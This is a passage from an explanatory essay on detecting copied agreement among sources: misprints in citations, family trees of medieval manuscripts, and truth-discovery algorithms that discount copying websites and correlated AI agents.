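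The range of 70 to 90 percent also describes famous papers better than ordinary ones. The first author to cite a paper cannot have copied the reference. In the model, about four of the first ten citing authors consult the original. Averaged over the citations of papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, about a third of citations in the model come from authors who consulted the original, and the other two thirds are copied.

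### Other ways for a misprint to recur

Some slips are easier to make than others, so two authors might make the same one separately. About two thirds of the distinct misprints had one wrong digit, one missing or extra digit, or two neighboring digits swapped. A typical reference offers more than fifty slips of this kind. A slip with a probability of one in fifty should account for about 4 of the 196 misprints, whereas the commonest one appeared 78 times. Chance could explain that only if 40 percent of all mistyped references contained the same slip. (*Read before you cite!* had made coincidence look far too unlikely. It put the number of ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong at 10,000, when there are only 36.)

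An author may also repeat a misprint from their own earlier paper. Among the 196 misprinted citations, Simkin and Roychowdhury found 39 repetitions in papers that shared an author with another paper containing the same misprint. Without these, *T* falls to 157 and the simple estimate rises from 23 to 29 percent. They also tried counting authors who repeated their own misprint as having consulted the original, which raises *D* from 45 to 56 and again gives 29 percent.

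Errors in the database are a more serious problem. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 of the citations that ISI listed as misprinted and found that 16 were correct in the published article. They treated this 18 percent error rate as tolerable. But the database errors may be spread unevenly, with many of them in the most common misprint. Stegmann (2002) identified that misprint as page 118 instead of 1181 in a mailing-list message with the same title as the paper, *Read before you cite!*. He checked five of the articles that supposedly contained it. Two did, but three had the correct page number, so in those three cases the database had dropped the last digit.

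Five articles are too few to give a rate, and Stegmann chose them because his library had them online. Still, the comparison of 78 with 4 is now much weaker evidence of copying. It rules out authors making the same slip by coincidence, but a clerk or program that repeatedly drops the last digit of a long page number could produce dozens of identical errors. If three fifths of the 78 came from the database, the simple estimate would rise from 0.23 to 0.30. Leaving out all 78 would raise it to 0.37.

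Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index on which the database rests, described on the same mailing list another way the database could create false copies (Garfield, 2007, *A mathematical theory of citing*). The index groups different versions of a reference under one heading. If that heading contains a misprint, every author in the group may appear to have made it. Garfield saw no way to establish copying except by looking at the citing papers. In the same exchange, Quentin Burrell, who had published on citation statistics, accused the pair of arithmetic mistakes that had led them to treat copying as the only explanation.

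### Later evidence

In *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, Liang and Zhong (2023) traced misprints in references to the two most cited papers in the world. Their results show how much the choice of misprints matters. Citations of a 1970 paper by Laemmli contained 16,622 errors in the volume or page, but only 559 distinct ones. The simple estimate of *R* is therefore 0.03, and each distinct error appears about 30 times on average. With roughly 224,000 citations, the copying model predicts an average of at most about 12 appearances, even if nobody consults the original. Something besides the copying in the model must have multiplied these errors.

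One likely cause of repeated misprints is that authors or databases kept making the same simple errors. In 8,764 of the errors, the reference gave the right volume but a wrong page, and only 49 of these errors were distinct. An opinion article in The Scientist compares two wrong page numbers for Laemmli's paper, which begins on page 680. Page 777 appeared in a few articles on closely related topics that also cited one another, which suggests copying. Page 681 appeared across unrelated fields, which suggests that many people made the same slip independently.

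Liang and Zhong focused on references with both a wrong volume and a wrong page, because the same double error rarely arises twice by chance. They put the probability of any particular error with one wrong digit in each number at 1 in 729. References to Laemmli's paper contained 463 double errors, 225 of them distinct, so *D*/*T* is 0.49. For the most cited paper, by Lowry and colleagues, the ratio is 370/665, or 0.56. These ratios suggest that authors copied about half of these references, well below the 70 to 90 percent that Simkin and Roychowdhury proposed. However, editors may catch double errors more often than single ones, which would make copying look rarer than it is.

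The double errors also show who copied from whom. In eight of the ten largest groups for Lowry's paper, at least one paper cited another that contained the same error, so its author had probably seen the wrong reference there. One group of seventeen papers had no such links, and Liang and Zhong suspect that its authors copied the reference without citing the paper they took it from. In another group, thirteen papers published between 1999 and 2007 all shared an author. The formula would count this as twelve acts of copying, although it was one team reusing its own mistake.

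Simkin and Roychowdhury summarize two earlier studies that traced individual errors by hand. Broadus found that a well-known book had misquoted the title of a paper, and that 34 of the 148 papers citing both works (23 percent) repeated the mistake. Hoerman and Nowicke studied a quotation into which two sociologists had introduced three distortions. Of seven papers that cited the sociologists and used the quotation, six repeated all three. The 23 percent probably underestimates copying in general, because an author who copied the reference from a correct list would not have the error.

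Researchers have also estimated copying from citation counts, without using misprints. In a second model by Simkin and Roychowdhury, each author picks five papers at random and copies each reference in them with probability 0.14, so that 70 percent of references are copies. The model matches the very unequal citation counts of papers in *Physical Review D*, including the 44 papers with 500 or more citations. *Modelling Citation Networks* (2014) describes a similar model in which an average list of 12 references contains 3.9 core papers, and the remaining two thirds or so come from the core papers' own lists. A good fit does not prove that authors behave this way, since differences in quality also make citation counts unequal. Simkin and Roychowdhury later had to let papers differ in "fitness" to match the data well.

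Estimates of the share copied run from about half to nine tenths. When the first paper appeared, a newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 20 percent was too low for *R* and estimated 50 percent. The double errors in references to the Laemmli and Lowry papers fit 50 percent better than 20 percent.

Errors in references have since become less common, so the method now has fewer misprints to work with. According to Doyle, in *accuracy of Thomson data*, about 10 percent of the references that the American Physical Society processed for the years 1893 to 1995 contained errors, but the rate fell to well under 1 percent once publishers could check references against a shared registry.

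The misprints that remain often come from software. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, checked 2.2 million citations in computer science papers and found 16 papers that cited another paper by the same wrong title. They traced this to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The error could have entered all 16 papers through that button, without anyone looking at another paper's reference list. In one other case, the researchers traced an error from a leading paper to later papers that had copied its reference. *Incorrect Citation Association for Articles in Online-Only Springer Nature Journals* (2025) links another set of mistaken citations to technical faults on a publisher's website.

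Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about how they prepare references. Seventy-three percent mostly used Google Scholar's cite button, and 5 percent copied entries from other papers. In addition, 41.5 percent admitted pasting in entries without checking them. A repeated error is still good evidence of a common source, but that source is likely to be a database record that many authors consulted directly, whereas in the model errors pass from paper to paper.

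### People who copy a reference and have read the paper

The title *Read before you cite!* implies that people who copy a reference have not read the paper. Critics quickly called this a fallacy. *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research center, pointed out that scientists often read a paper one day and look up its citation details elsewhere on another day. Garfield made the same objection.

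Simkin and Roychowdhury had two replies to the objection that someone could copy a reference and still have read the paper. Before the internet, copying a reference from a list took about as much effort as copying it from the paper itself, so someone with the paper at hand had little reason to use the list. And anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. Neither reply covers a scientist who read the paper years earlier and no longer had it at hand. Simkin and Roychowdhury later conceded that they could not prove that copiers had not read the paper, but kept calling them "non-readers" as the simplest assumption.

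They also defined a reader generously, as someone who had at least consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a widely used database. An author who clicks a cite button therefore counts as a reader, but the formula counts that author as a copier if the button returns a wrong title.

Researchers can ask authors directly about their reading. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in papers published in 2015. The authors rated 54 percent of the references as having had little or no influence on their work, and they knew little of many references beyond the abstract. They knew highly cited papers better. The chance that a reference had influenced the work in a major way was 6 percent if it had a single citation and 16 percent if it had 1,000. The misprint method works only for highly cited papers, because only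 they collect enough misprints, and these are the papers that people who copy a citation are most likely to have read.

The model's assumption that authors find papers through other papers' reference lists also fits recent work poorly. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) surveyed authors about how they had first learned of 12,149 references. They could give more than one answer, and reported finding 64 percent through a database search and 25 percent in another paper's reference list. Most of the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted date from decades when such searches were harder, so the survey limits how far their estimate applies to recent papers.

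### What going back to the original is worth

Even a perfect estimate of *R* would measure only how often authors went back to the original. The strength of the evidence from their agreement also depends on what they agree about. For example, everyone who opens the journal sees for themselves that the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper begins on page 1181, so their reports of the page number are independent. With *R* = 0.17, about 730 of the 4,301 citations are such reports, and consensus inflation is about 6.

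An author who reads every page of the paper and repeats its conclusion that the theory is correct has taken that claim from Kosterlitz and Thouless, just as someone who copied the reference has. The 730 readers add evidence only if they pass Goldman's test, for instance by reworking the calculation or testing the theory in a laboratory. Misprints don't reveal whether they did, because a physicist who spent a year testing the theory may have pasted the reference from a colleague's list, and one who copied it carefully from the journal may have tested nothing. *R* therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of independent sources for the theory.

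The same holds for the warehouse fire, and would hold for any claim on the web. Misspelled names could help estimate how many of the thirty newspapers took the story directly from the agency and how many took it from another newspaper. But if all thirty had taken it directly from the agency, *R* would be 1, and the story would still have only one source.

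## Can the family tree of a copied text be reconstructed?

Editors of ancient and medieval works have long had to discount copied agreement. The author's own manuscript has usually disappeared, and the surviving handwritten copies disagree. If many scribes copied a manuscript that contained a mistake, the mistake may now appear in more copies than the correct text. Editors therefore work out which copies descend from which and draw a *stemma*, a family tree of the surviving texts. The procedure is usually named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German classicist. Giovanni Palumbo points out in the *Handbook of Stemmatology*, edited by Roelli (2020), that Lachmann contributed little to its main steps, which many scholars developed together.

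### Why shared errors group manuscripts

Like the misprint counts, the method relies on shared errors, because scribes who each copied the original accurately will agree without having seen each other's work. Editors call any departure from the original text an "error," even a deliberate one. Manuscripts that share an error form a family descended from the copy in which it first appeared.

A shared error is good evidence of common ancestry only if two scribes are unlikely to have made it separately and a later scribe could not easily have corrected it. Paolo Chiesa gives an example in Roelli's handbook. Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius survives in three main manuscripts, known as S, V and L. Where S correctly has *ac talibus* ("and such"), V and L both have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. V and L must therefore descend from a lost manuscript that was not an ancestor of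 S. All three have a form of *fama* ("fame") where Seneca named the *Faba* mime, a crude kind of farce, so all three descend from an earlier lost manuscript. V and L also share *nimium* ("a lot") in place of *mimum* ("mime"), but Chiesa gives this little weight because two scribes could easily have replaced the same rare word with a common one.

### A majority that loses

Suppose that five manuscripts of a chronicle describe a famine that ended when grain ships arrived.

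| Manuscript | Number of ships | What the bishop did | Missing only here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | forty | sold his silver and fed the town until harvest | the date |
| B | forty | sold his silver and fed the town until harvest | the harbor's name |
| C | fourteen | sold his until harvest | the captain's name |
| D | fourteen | sold his until harvest | the price of grain |
| E | fourteen | sold his until harvest | the last sentence |

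C, D and E lack the same five words. Two scribes are unlikely to have skipped exactly those words by coincidence, and nobody could restore them by guessing. Each of the five manuscripts also lacks something that the other four have, so none of them is the source of another. C, D and E therefore descend from a lost copy that lacked the five words. A and B have no error in common. The simplest stemma has three lines from the original: one to A, one to B, and one to the lost copy and its descendants C, D and E.

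A count of manuscripts favors "fourteen" by three to two. But the agreement of C, D and E shows only what their lost ancestor said, so a count of lines favors "forty" by two to one. Suppose each line had a probability *q* of swapping one number for the other. If the original had "forty", only the lost copy's line made a swap, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*)². If it had "fourteen", A and B both made the same swap, which has probability *q*²(1 − *q*). The likelihood ratio in favor of "forty" is therefore

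(1 − *q*)/*q*,

which is 99 if *q* is 0.01. It falls to 3 if scribes confused the two numerals one time in four.

If another 87 descendants of the lost copy turned up, all with "fourteen", the count would be ninety manuscripts to two. The ratio would stay the same, because the new manuscripts would only be further evidence of what the lost copy contained. But if A and B turned out to share an error that the other manuscripts lack, they would form a single line. Either number would then require one swap, so the ratio would be 1 and the editor would have to choose on other grounds, such as the author's style.

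A and B are independent evidence only of what the chronicler wrote. If the chronicler miscounted the ships, even a perfect stemma would only recover the wrong number.

### How programs build a tree

A program first aligns the texts, so that it compares each word with its counterpart in the other copies. Someone must then decide which differences count and give each reading a code. Moors and McCollum (2025), in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree*, studied eighteen copies of the *Martijn Trilogy*, a Middle Dutch poem by Jacob van Maerlant. The alignment program treated different spellings of the poem's first word, including *waphene*, *vvaphene*, *uuapene* and *wapen*, as different readings, so Moors and McCollum coded the differences by hand. Where some manuscripts end a line with *heet* and others with *wreet*, their table has a 1 or a 2, and it marks the place as missing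 for manuscripts that have lost the line.

One way to choose a family tree is to pick the one that requires the fewest changes, a criterion biologists call *parsimony*. Merivuori and Roos, in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology*, imagine a rumor that survives in four versions: "Tweety is a bird", "Sweety is a bird", "Sweety has a bird" and "Tweety is a nerd". If "Sweety has a bird" came from "Sweety is a bird", the tree needs only three changes. If it came straight from "Tweety is a bird", two people must have written "Sweety" separately, and the tree needs four. The same three changes connect the versions whichever came first, so the wording alone does not show which is the original. Editors have to identify the original from dates or by judging which reading gave rise to the other.

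Other programs measure the distance between every pair of texts and look for a tree whose path lengths match those distances. "Tweety is a nerd" and "Sweety has a bird" differ in three words, so they should be three steps apart in the tree. *Neighbor-joining*, a common distance method, builds the tree by repeatedly connecting a pair of texts or groups. A program can also measure distance with file compression. If two texts share long passages, compressing them together produces a file hardly larger than compressing one alone.

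Bayesian programs apply the rule for revising probabilities to whole trees:

P(tree | texts) ∝ P(texts | tree) × P(tree),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The user supplies a model of how often scribes change a text, from which the program calculates how probable the surviving texts are under a given tree. There are too many possible trees to check them all, so the program draws a large sample in which more probable trees appear more often. If a group of manuscripts appears together in 80 percent of the sampled trees, its estimated probability is 80 percent. Parsimony and neighbor-joining produce a single best tree unless the user repeats the analysis on altered data, so they give less indication of which branches are doubtful.

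### Tests on texts with a known tree

Researchers can check these programs on texts that volunteers have copied for the purpose. The largest of these collections, Heinrichi, comes from the University of Helsinki, where the organizers and 17 volunteers made 67 handwritten copies of an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry. Merivuori and Roos report that the organizers hid 30 of the copies and deleted parts of some of the other 37, to imitate the losses that real editors face. Some copies combined more than one source.

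The score compares distances, counted in steps along the tree. For any three texts X, Y and Z, Z may be closer to X, closer to Y or equally close to both. A program earns one point if the result is the same in its tree and the true tree, half a point if only one tree has a tie, and nothing if the results are opposite. The score is the percentage of possible points earned. A graph with no connections makes every comparison a tie and still scores slightly more than 50 percent.

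Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä used this measure to compare ten methods on Heinrichi and two other hand-copied collections. One uses the opening of the German poem *Parzival* in English translation, and the other a French translation of an essay by Stig Dagerman, *Notre besoin de consolation*. The University of Helsinki results include these scores, in percent:

| Method | Heinrichi | Parzival | Notre besoin |
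|---|---|---|---|
| RHM (least change, measured by compression) | 76.0 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Parsimony | 74.4 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| Neighbor-joining | 64.4 | 81.5 | 76.2 |
| ParsimonySplits (draws a network) | 56.8 | 83.7 | 71.6 |
| CompLearn (compression distance) | 52.7 | 81.5 | 70.6 |

The best result on Heinrichi scores only about halfway between an empty graph and a perfect tree. The ranking of methods also changes between collections. CompLearn beats parsimony on *Parzival* but scores little better than an empty graph on Heinrichi.

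Merivuori and Roos traced part of CompLearn's failure to the deleted passages. Two copies that lack the same long passage resemble each other more than either resembles a complete text, so the program tended to group damaged copies together. When Merivuori and Roos filled each gap with words drawn at random from the same place in the other copies, the score rose from 53 to 61 percent.

The score does not measure the direction of copying. When the organizers scored direction separately, a neighbor-joining tree got 58 percent, which is unsurprising because that method is not designed to find the original. Roos and Heikkilä's comparison did not include Bayesian programs or stemmata drawn by human editors, so it does not show whether either would have done better.

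Moors and McCollum tried a Bayesian program on the *Martijn Trilogy*, whose true family tree is unknown. Two editors had drawn a tree from ten manuscripts in 1918, and eight more manuscripts have since been found. Before using the Bayesian program, Moors and McCollum tried one that follows the common-error method. With all eighteen manuscripts, it produced contradictions that it could not resolve, and increasing the number of coded differences from 116 to 435 produced more.

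In four analyses, each sampling 100 million trees, the Bayesian program largely reproduced the early history that the editors had proposed in 1918. Two of the analyses treated every reading as equally likely to be original, so their agreement with the editors did not depend on the editors' opinions about which readings were original. This agreement is still weaker evidence than a test against a known tree, because the same misleading manuscripts could have affected both the program and the editors. The analyses also implied that an average scribe changed between 25 and 70 percent of the coded places in a single copying, which Moors and McCollum consider suspiciously high. The estimate may be too high because the program gave every lost ancestor exactly two descendants, when some manuscripts surely had more.

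### Coincidence, mixture and correction

Scribes often make the same simple mistake independently. A check for this compares two places in the text, each of which has an original reading and one error. A manuscript may have neither error, only the first, only the second, or both. If each error arose once, nobody corrected it and every scribe copied from a single source, at most three of these combinations can exist. This is because, if any manuscript has both errors, the later error arose in a copy that already had the earlier one, so the later error never occurs alone. When all four combinations appear, a scribe must have made an error that another had already made, corrected one or combined sources. Philipp Roelli and Dieter Bachmann wrote a program that gives more weight to places that pass this check when compared with many other places.

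Significant errors can be scarce, however. One study in Roelli's handbook compared five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* with direct copies of them and found that the professional scribes introduced a significant new error only about once in 800 lines. Short poems and letters therefore rarely contain enough errors to construct a stemma, and short posts on the web would have the same problem. Editors supplement the few significant errors with long series of weaker agreements. Any one of these could be a coincidence, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

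*Contamination*, in which a scribe combines several sources, is harder to deal with. Newspapers do the same when they merge the accounts of two agencies. A careful scribe with two manuscripts can take the better readings from each and produce a text with hardly any errors. Chiesa warns that an editor may mistake such a copy for the best manuscript and put it at the top of the family tree. Paul Maas, who wrote the classic account of the method in 1927, believed contamination had no remedy.

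Later scholars found partial remedies. If a scribe switched sources partway through, trees built from different passages will differ. Scribes did this in more than 15 percent of the manuscripts of the *Commedia*, according to one estimate. If the scribe used both sources throughout, a program can draw a network that links a text to two others. Jean-Baptiste Guillaumin tried this on ten invented manuscripts, and the network linked the mixed one to both of its sources. With a heavily mixed real text, the network was hard to read. A program that explicitly allows a text to have two parents works reliably only for about 20 to 30 texts.

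Scribes also corrected what they copied. If a scribe repairs a nonsensical word, the new manuscript no longer has the error that would have revealed its family. Editors therefore look for physical evidence and for damage that a scribe could not repair by reasoning, such as missing lines. A speck of straw once stuck to a page of a manuscript of Euripides, and the scribe of another manuscript copied it as a punctuation mark. The straw came off in 1960, but the false punctuation still shows which manuscript was the source. Such evidence doesn't help when the author revised the work and both versions circulated, because two conflicting readings may then both be original rather than errors.

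### Bédier's two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, used the common-error method before he turned against it. He examined 110 family trees (stemmata) of French texts and found that 105 split into exactly two branches at the top. When two branches disagree, neither reading has a majority, so editors can choose the one they prefer. Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously drew such trees to keep this freedom. He recommended printing one good manuscript and correcting only its obvious mistakes.

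The main reply is that most manuscripts have been lost, including whole branches of the family tree. Guidi and Trovato deleted texts from the tree of a printed sixteenth-century work, which had three branches and about thirty known editions. Deleting 10 to 30 percent of the texts changed little. When they deleted 70 to 90 percent, the chance that only two branches would remain was at least 60 percent. Such losses are realistic, since the early printed books whose print runs Trovato could find had lost at least 73 percent of their copies. Critics objected that printed books spread differently from manuscripts. Trovato answered that a model need not reproduce every feature of what it represents.

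The loss of manuscripts probably explains many of Bédier's 105 two-branched trees. Editors may also have been biased, since loss might produce two branches only 60 percent of the time or somewhat more, and Bédier found them in 95 percent of trees. Loss doesn't answer his practical objection, because a split of one branch against one leaves the likelihood ratio at 1, whatever caused the split.

Trees drawn by software cannot settle the dispute, because the programs favor two-way splits. Bordalejo (2015) explains in *The Genealogy of Texts* that a standard program draws three branches from one point only if the three texts differ equally from their source and no pair has more in common than another. Chance similarities almost always prevent this, even when three scribes copied the same manuscript.

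### Should philologists borrow from biology?

Most tree-building programs come from biology, where researchers use them to infer the descent of species from DNA. Some philologists, including Bengt Alexanderson, reject their use on manuscripts. They argue that genes mutate without intention, while scribes misread, improve and compare the texts they copy. They also object that the programs usually count every difference, although editors trust only a few kinds of error. Biologists normally compare living species, none of which is the ancestor of another, but a surviving manuscript may well be the source of other surviving manuscripts. Standard programs place every manuscript at the end of a branch, even if others descend from it.

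Defenders reply that biology has similar complications. Bacteria exchange genes, as scribes combine sources, and unrelated species can evolve the same feature, as two scribes can independently make the same slip. Caroline Macé and Tara Andrews argue that even trivial differences carry some information about descent when there are enough of them. Researchers have also written programs specifically for texts, and some of these allow a surviving manuscript to be an ancestor of others.

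Bordalejo thinks much of the quarrel comes from misreading the software's output. A program that receives only the wording of manuscripts can produce a hypothesis about how the wordings are related, but reconstructing the manuscripts' history requires other evidence. Peter Robinson used scribes' notes and dates to establish that one manuscript of an Old Norse poem was the source of a second, which was the source of a third. The software placed the three side by side but did not show this order, because their wording was not enough to establish it.

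The Heinrichi scores give some support for using biological methods on texts. Parsimony, a method from biology, came within two points of RHM, which was designed for texts, though both got many relationships wrong. Biological programs have even been useful for stories that people retold from memory. For example, Jamshid Tehrani used one to study versions of *Little Red Riding Hood*.

But all these programs will connect whatever texts they are given. Bordalejo notes that an editor must first decide whether the texts are versions of the same work. That is usually easy for manuscripts of a poem, but for news reports it is what a reader needs to find out. A standard program given all 34 reports of the warehouse fire would join the three street reporters' articles to the agency's reprints in a single tree. An editor who looked for shared errors would find none linking the two groups, and would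 have some reason to put them in separate trees. But as Bédier observed, the absence of shared errors does not prove independence, because a careful copyist may leave none.

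## Can copying be detected from the claims alone, when the wording differs?

Editors group manuscripts by the mistakes they share, and the same reasoning works on facts, whatever words express them. If two online bookshops name the same wrong author for a book, one may have copied the other, even if their pages look nothing alike. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) began a line of database research that looks for copying in this way. The program it describes doesn't use the wording, only a table of the value each website gives for each item, such as a particular book's author list.

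### Why a shared false value points to copying

As with misprints, two websites are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, because a factual question usually has one right answer (the capital of New Jersey is Trenton) and many wrong ones.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling up Copy Detection*, turn this into a score. Suppose two websites give the same value for an item. Let *P* be the probability that the value is true, *A* the accuracy of each website (the share of its values that are true) and *n* the number of possible false values, all equally likely. If the websites work independently, the probability of such a match is

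*I* = *PA*² + (1 − *P*)(1 − *A*)²/*n*.

The last term contains *n* because the second website must hit on the same mistake as the first. If one website copied the value, only the original had to produce it, which has probability

*O* = *PA* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *A*).

A copier may still find out some things for itself. Let *s* be the copying rate, the probability that a copier takes any particular item from the original. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for copying:

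score = ln(1 − *s* + *s* × *O*/*I*).

In this example, the copying rate is 0.8 and there are 50 possible false values. If two websites with accuracy 0.2 share a value that is probably false (*P* = 0.01), *O* is 0.794 and *I* is 0.01307. The score is ln(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.794/0.01307), or about 3.89, so the shared value multiplies the odds of copying by 49. If two websites with accuracy 0.8 share a value that is probably true (*P* = 0.99), *O* is again 0.794 but *I* is 0.6336. The score is only 0.18, so the shared value multiplies the odds by 1.2.

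These examples differ in both truth and accuracy. The formula gives the following scores for all four combinations:

| Accuracy of both websites | Shared value probably false | Shared value probably true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.89 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 3.14 | 0.18 |

A shared true value is weak evidence of copying only if the websites are accurate. Websites that are usually wrong seldom agree on the truth, so copying is more likely when they do. If two websites give different values, the score is ln(1 − *s*), or −1.61, because at least that item was not copied.

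The scores for separate items add up. In an example from Li and colleagues, two websites agree that the capitals of New Jersey, Arizona, New York and Florida are Atlantic City, Phoenix, New York City and Miami, and disagree about Texas. Their total score is 11.58. With a prior probability of 10 percent for copying in each direction, the probability of independence falls from 0.80 to 0.00004. Two other websites, each 99 percent accurate, agree on four correct capitals. Each match adds only about 0.01, and the probability of independence falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

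The score is high only when there are many possible false answers. If a fire could have started in just two rooms, *n* is 1, and two websites with accuracy 0.8 that share a probably false answer score 1.33 instead of 3.14. A popular misconception has a similar effect, because people who are wrong often give the same false answer. Dong and colleagues therefore offer a version that replaces 1/*n* with the probability that two mistaken websites choose the same false answer.

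### Estimating truth, accuracy and copying together

The formula requires *P* and *A*, which nobody knows at the start. Finding the true values requires knowing which websites are accurate and which are copiers, but judging accuracy and copying requires knowing the true values. Programs for *truth discovery* deal with this by starting from a guess and improving it in rounds. Dong and colleagues use these steps:

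1. Give every website the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Calculate the probability of copying for each pair of websites.
3. For each item, add up the votes for each value. An accurate website's vote counts for more, and a probable copier's vote counts for less.
4. Set each website's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the accuracies no longer change.

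The discount in step 3 is the probability that a website copied the value from one already counted. Suppose three equally accurate websites give the same value, the probability of copying between any two is 40 percent, and the copying rate is 0.8. The first website gets a full vote, the second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the third gets 0.68², or 0.46. The total, 2.14 votes, is roughly the effective number of sources, and calculating it requires no record of which website copied which.

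Weighting sources by accuracy lets a minority answer win. In an example from *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015), two of three sources give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace. The program selects Hawaii because the source that gives it has a better record on other politicians.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the whole loop with five websites that list the employers of five computer scientists. Site 1 lists every employer correctly. Sites 4 and 5 copied from Site 3, and Site 5 introduced an error.

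| Scientist | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

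A majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. In the first round of the loop, the estimated probability of copying is 0.99 for each pair among Sites 3, 4 and 5. It is 0.87 for Sites 1 and 2, which are independent but agree on three items that the program has not yet identified as true. After the program discounts votes for probable copying, Google narrowly beats Washington for Halevy, by 2.1 to 2.0, but BEA still leads for Carey. Site 1's estimated accuracy then rises from round to round, while Site 3's falls. In the fourth round, UC Irvine overtakes BEA for Carey, and all five answers are right. By the eleventh round, the estimated accuracy is 0.97 for Site 1 and 0.40 for Site 3.

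The researchers also tried the method on 877 online bookstores' author lists for 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote found the right author list for 71 percent of them. Weighting by accuracy alone raised this to 79 percent, discounting copies alone raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. The program found 508 pairs of stores with probable copying between them. The ten stores with the largest number of probable copiers were not especially reliable, since a majority vote among them was right for only 58 percent of the books.

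This test checked the author lists, not whether the 508 pairs had copied. A later comparison also casts some doubt on the gain. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014) found that none of the twelve methods they ran was always the most accurate. On a reformatted version of the bookstore data, a method that detects copying and one that assumes independence tied for the best score, 98.1 percent. How much copy detection helps on these data may therefore depend on how researchers prepare and score them.

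### How the loop can settle on the wrong answer

The loop has to test for copying before it counts votes, as Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain in *Data Fusion*. If a program began with a plain majority vote and most websites had copied the same error, it would accept the error as true, and the websites that shared it would appear to agree on a true value. For two websites with accuracy 0.8, the copying score for that item would drop from 3.14 to 0.18. The program would then raise its estimate of the copiers' accuracy, which would lower the score further, to about 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.99. Each round would make the copying harder to detect and the error harder to correct.

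Testing first does not always prevent this. One simulation by Dong and colleagues had ten independent websites and nine that copied from one of them. The method worked well until the independent websites were wrong 90 percent of the time. At that error rate, they seldom agreed with one another, so the copied values came out slightly ahead even after the discount. The program rated the copiers as more accurate in the next round, so that they "gradually dominate the results". Adding more independent websites to the simulation eliminated the problem.

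Berti-Equille returned to the problem in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), which studies AI agents that answer the same questions, where several agents run on the same language model and so tend to make the same mistakes. She argues that looking for shared errors is circular when agents sharing a model are the majority, because their answers determine what the program takes to be true. Her two alternatives ignore the current estimate of the truth. One groups agents by their known underlying model, and the other groups agents that agree unusually often, whether right or wrong. Each group then gets about one vote.

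This raised the combined accuracy of thirteen agents on 10,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.4 percent with a majority vote to 70.7 percent. The largest group in that pool was also the least accurate. When Berti-Equille varied the pool, discounting helped if the largest group was weaker than the other agents and hurt if it was the strongest. She found no statistic that could distinguish these cases without the correct answers. But on three of four tests, 20 questions with known answers were enough to pick one agent that beat every method of combining the agents' answers. Independently checking a few facts may help more than finding a better way to count votes.

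### Stock prices and flight times

The best evidence about copying on real websites comes from Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011 and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. For flights, they took the three airlines' own websites as correct. For stocks, they used a vote among five well-known financial sites, so any error that most of those five shared would count as correct.

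The researchers found the copying from outward signs, not from shared errors. Eleven stock websites had the same layout and nearly identical data, all from a company called Financial Content, and two others had announced a merger. Sixteen flight websites fell into five groups. Some displayed a partner's logo, some redirected searches to another site, and some embedded another site's search form. They then kept one website from each group, chosen at random, and took the most common value for each item.

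| Method | Stock values correct | Flight values correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all websites | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote, known copies removed | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Automatic copy detection, with accuracy weights | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Known copies removed, with accuracies measured in advance | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Removing the known copies eliminated about a sixth of the errors for stocks and nearly half for flights. It helped more with flights because the copied flight data was less accurate. The two largest flight groups were only 71 and 53 percent accurate, and their errors often became the most common value. The large stock group was 92 percent accurate, so its extra votes mostly went to true values.

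Li and colleagues tested automatic copy detection by comparing the program with an otherwise identical version that ignored copying. Copy detection fixed 70 errors and introduced 10 in the flight data, but fixed only 33 and introduced 136 in the stock data. The program treated any number that differed from the true one as false, however close it was. Websites with the same nearly correct figure therefore appeared to share an error, and the program detected copying between many pairs of websites.

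Most methods that weighted flight websites by estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain majority vote. Groups of websites with copied data outvoted the others, so the methods rated them as highly accurate and gave them still more weight. When the researchers supplied measured accuracies instead, every method beat the majority vote.

### Indirect copying

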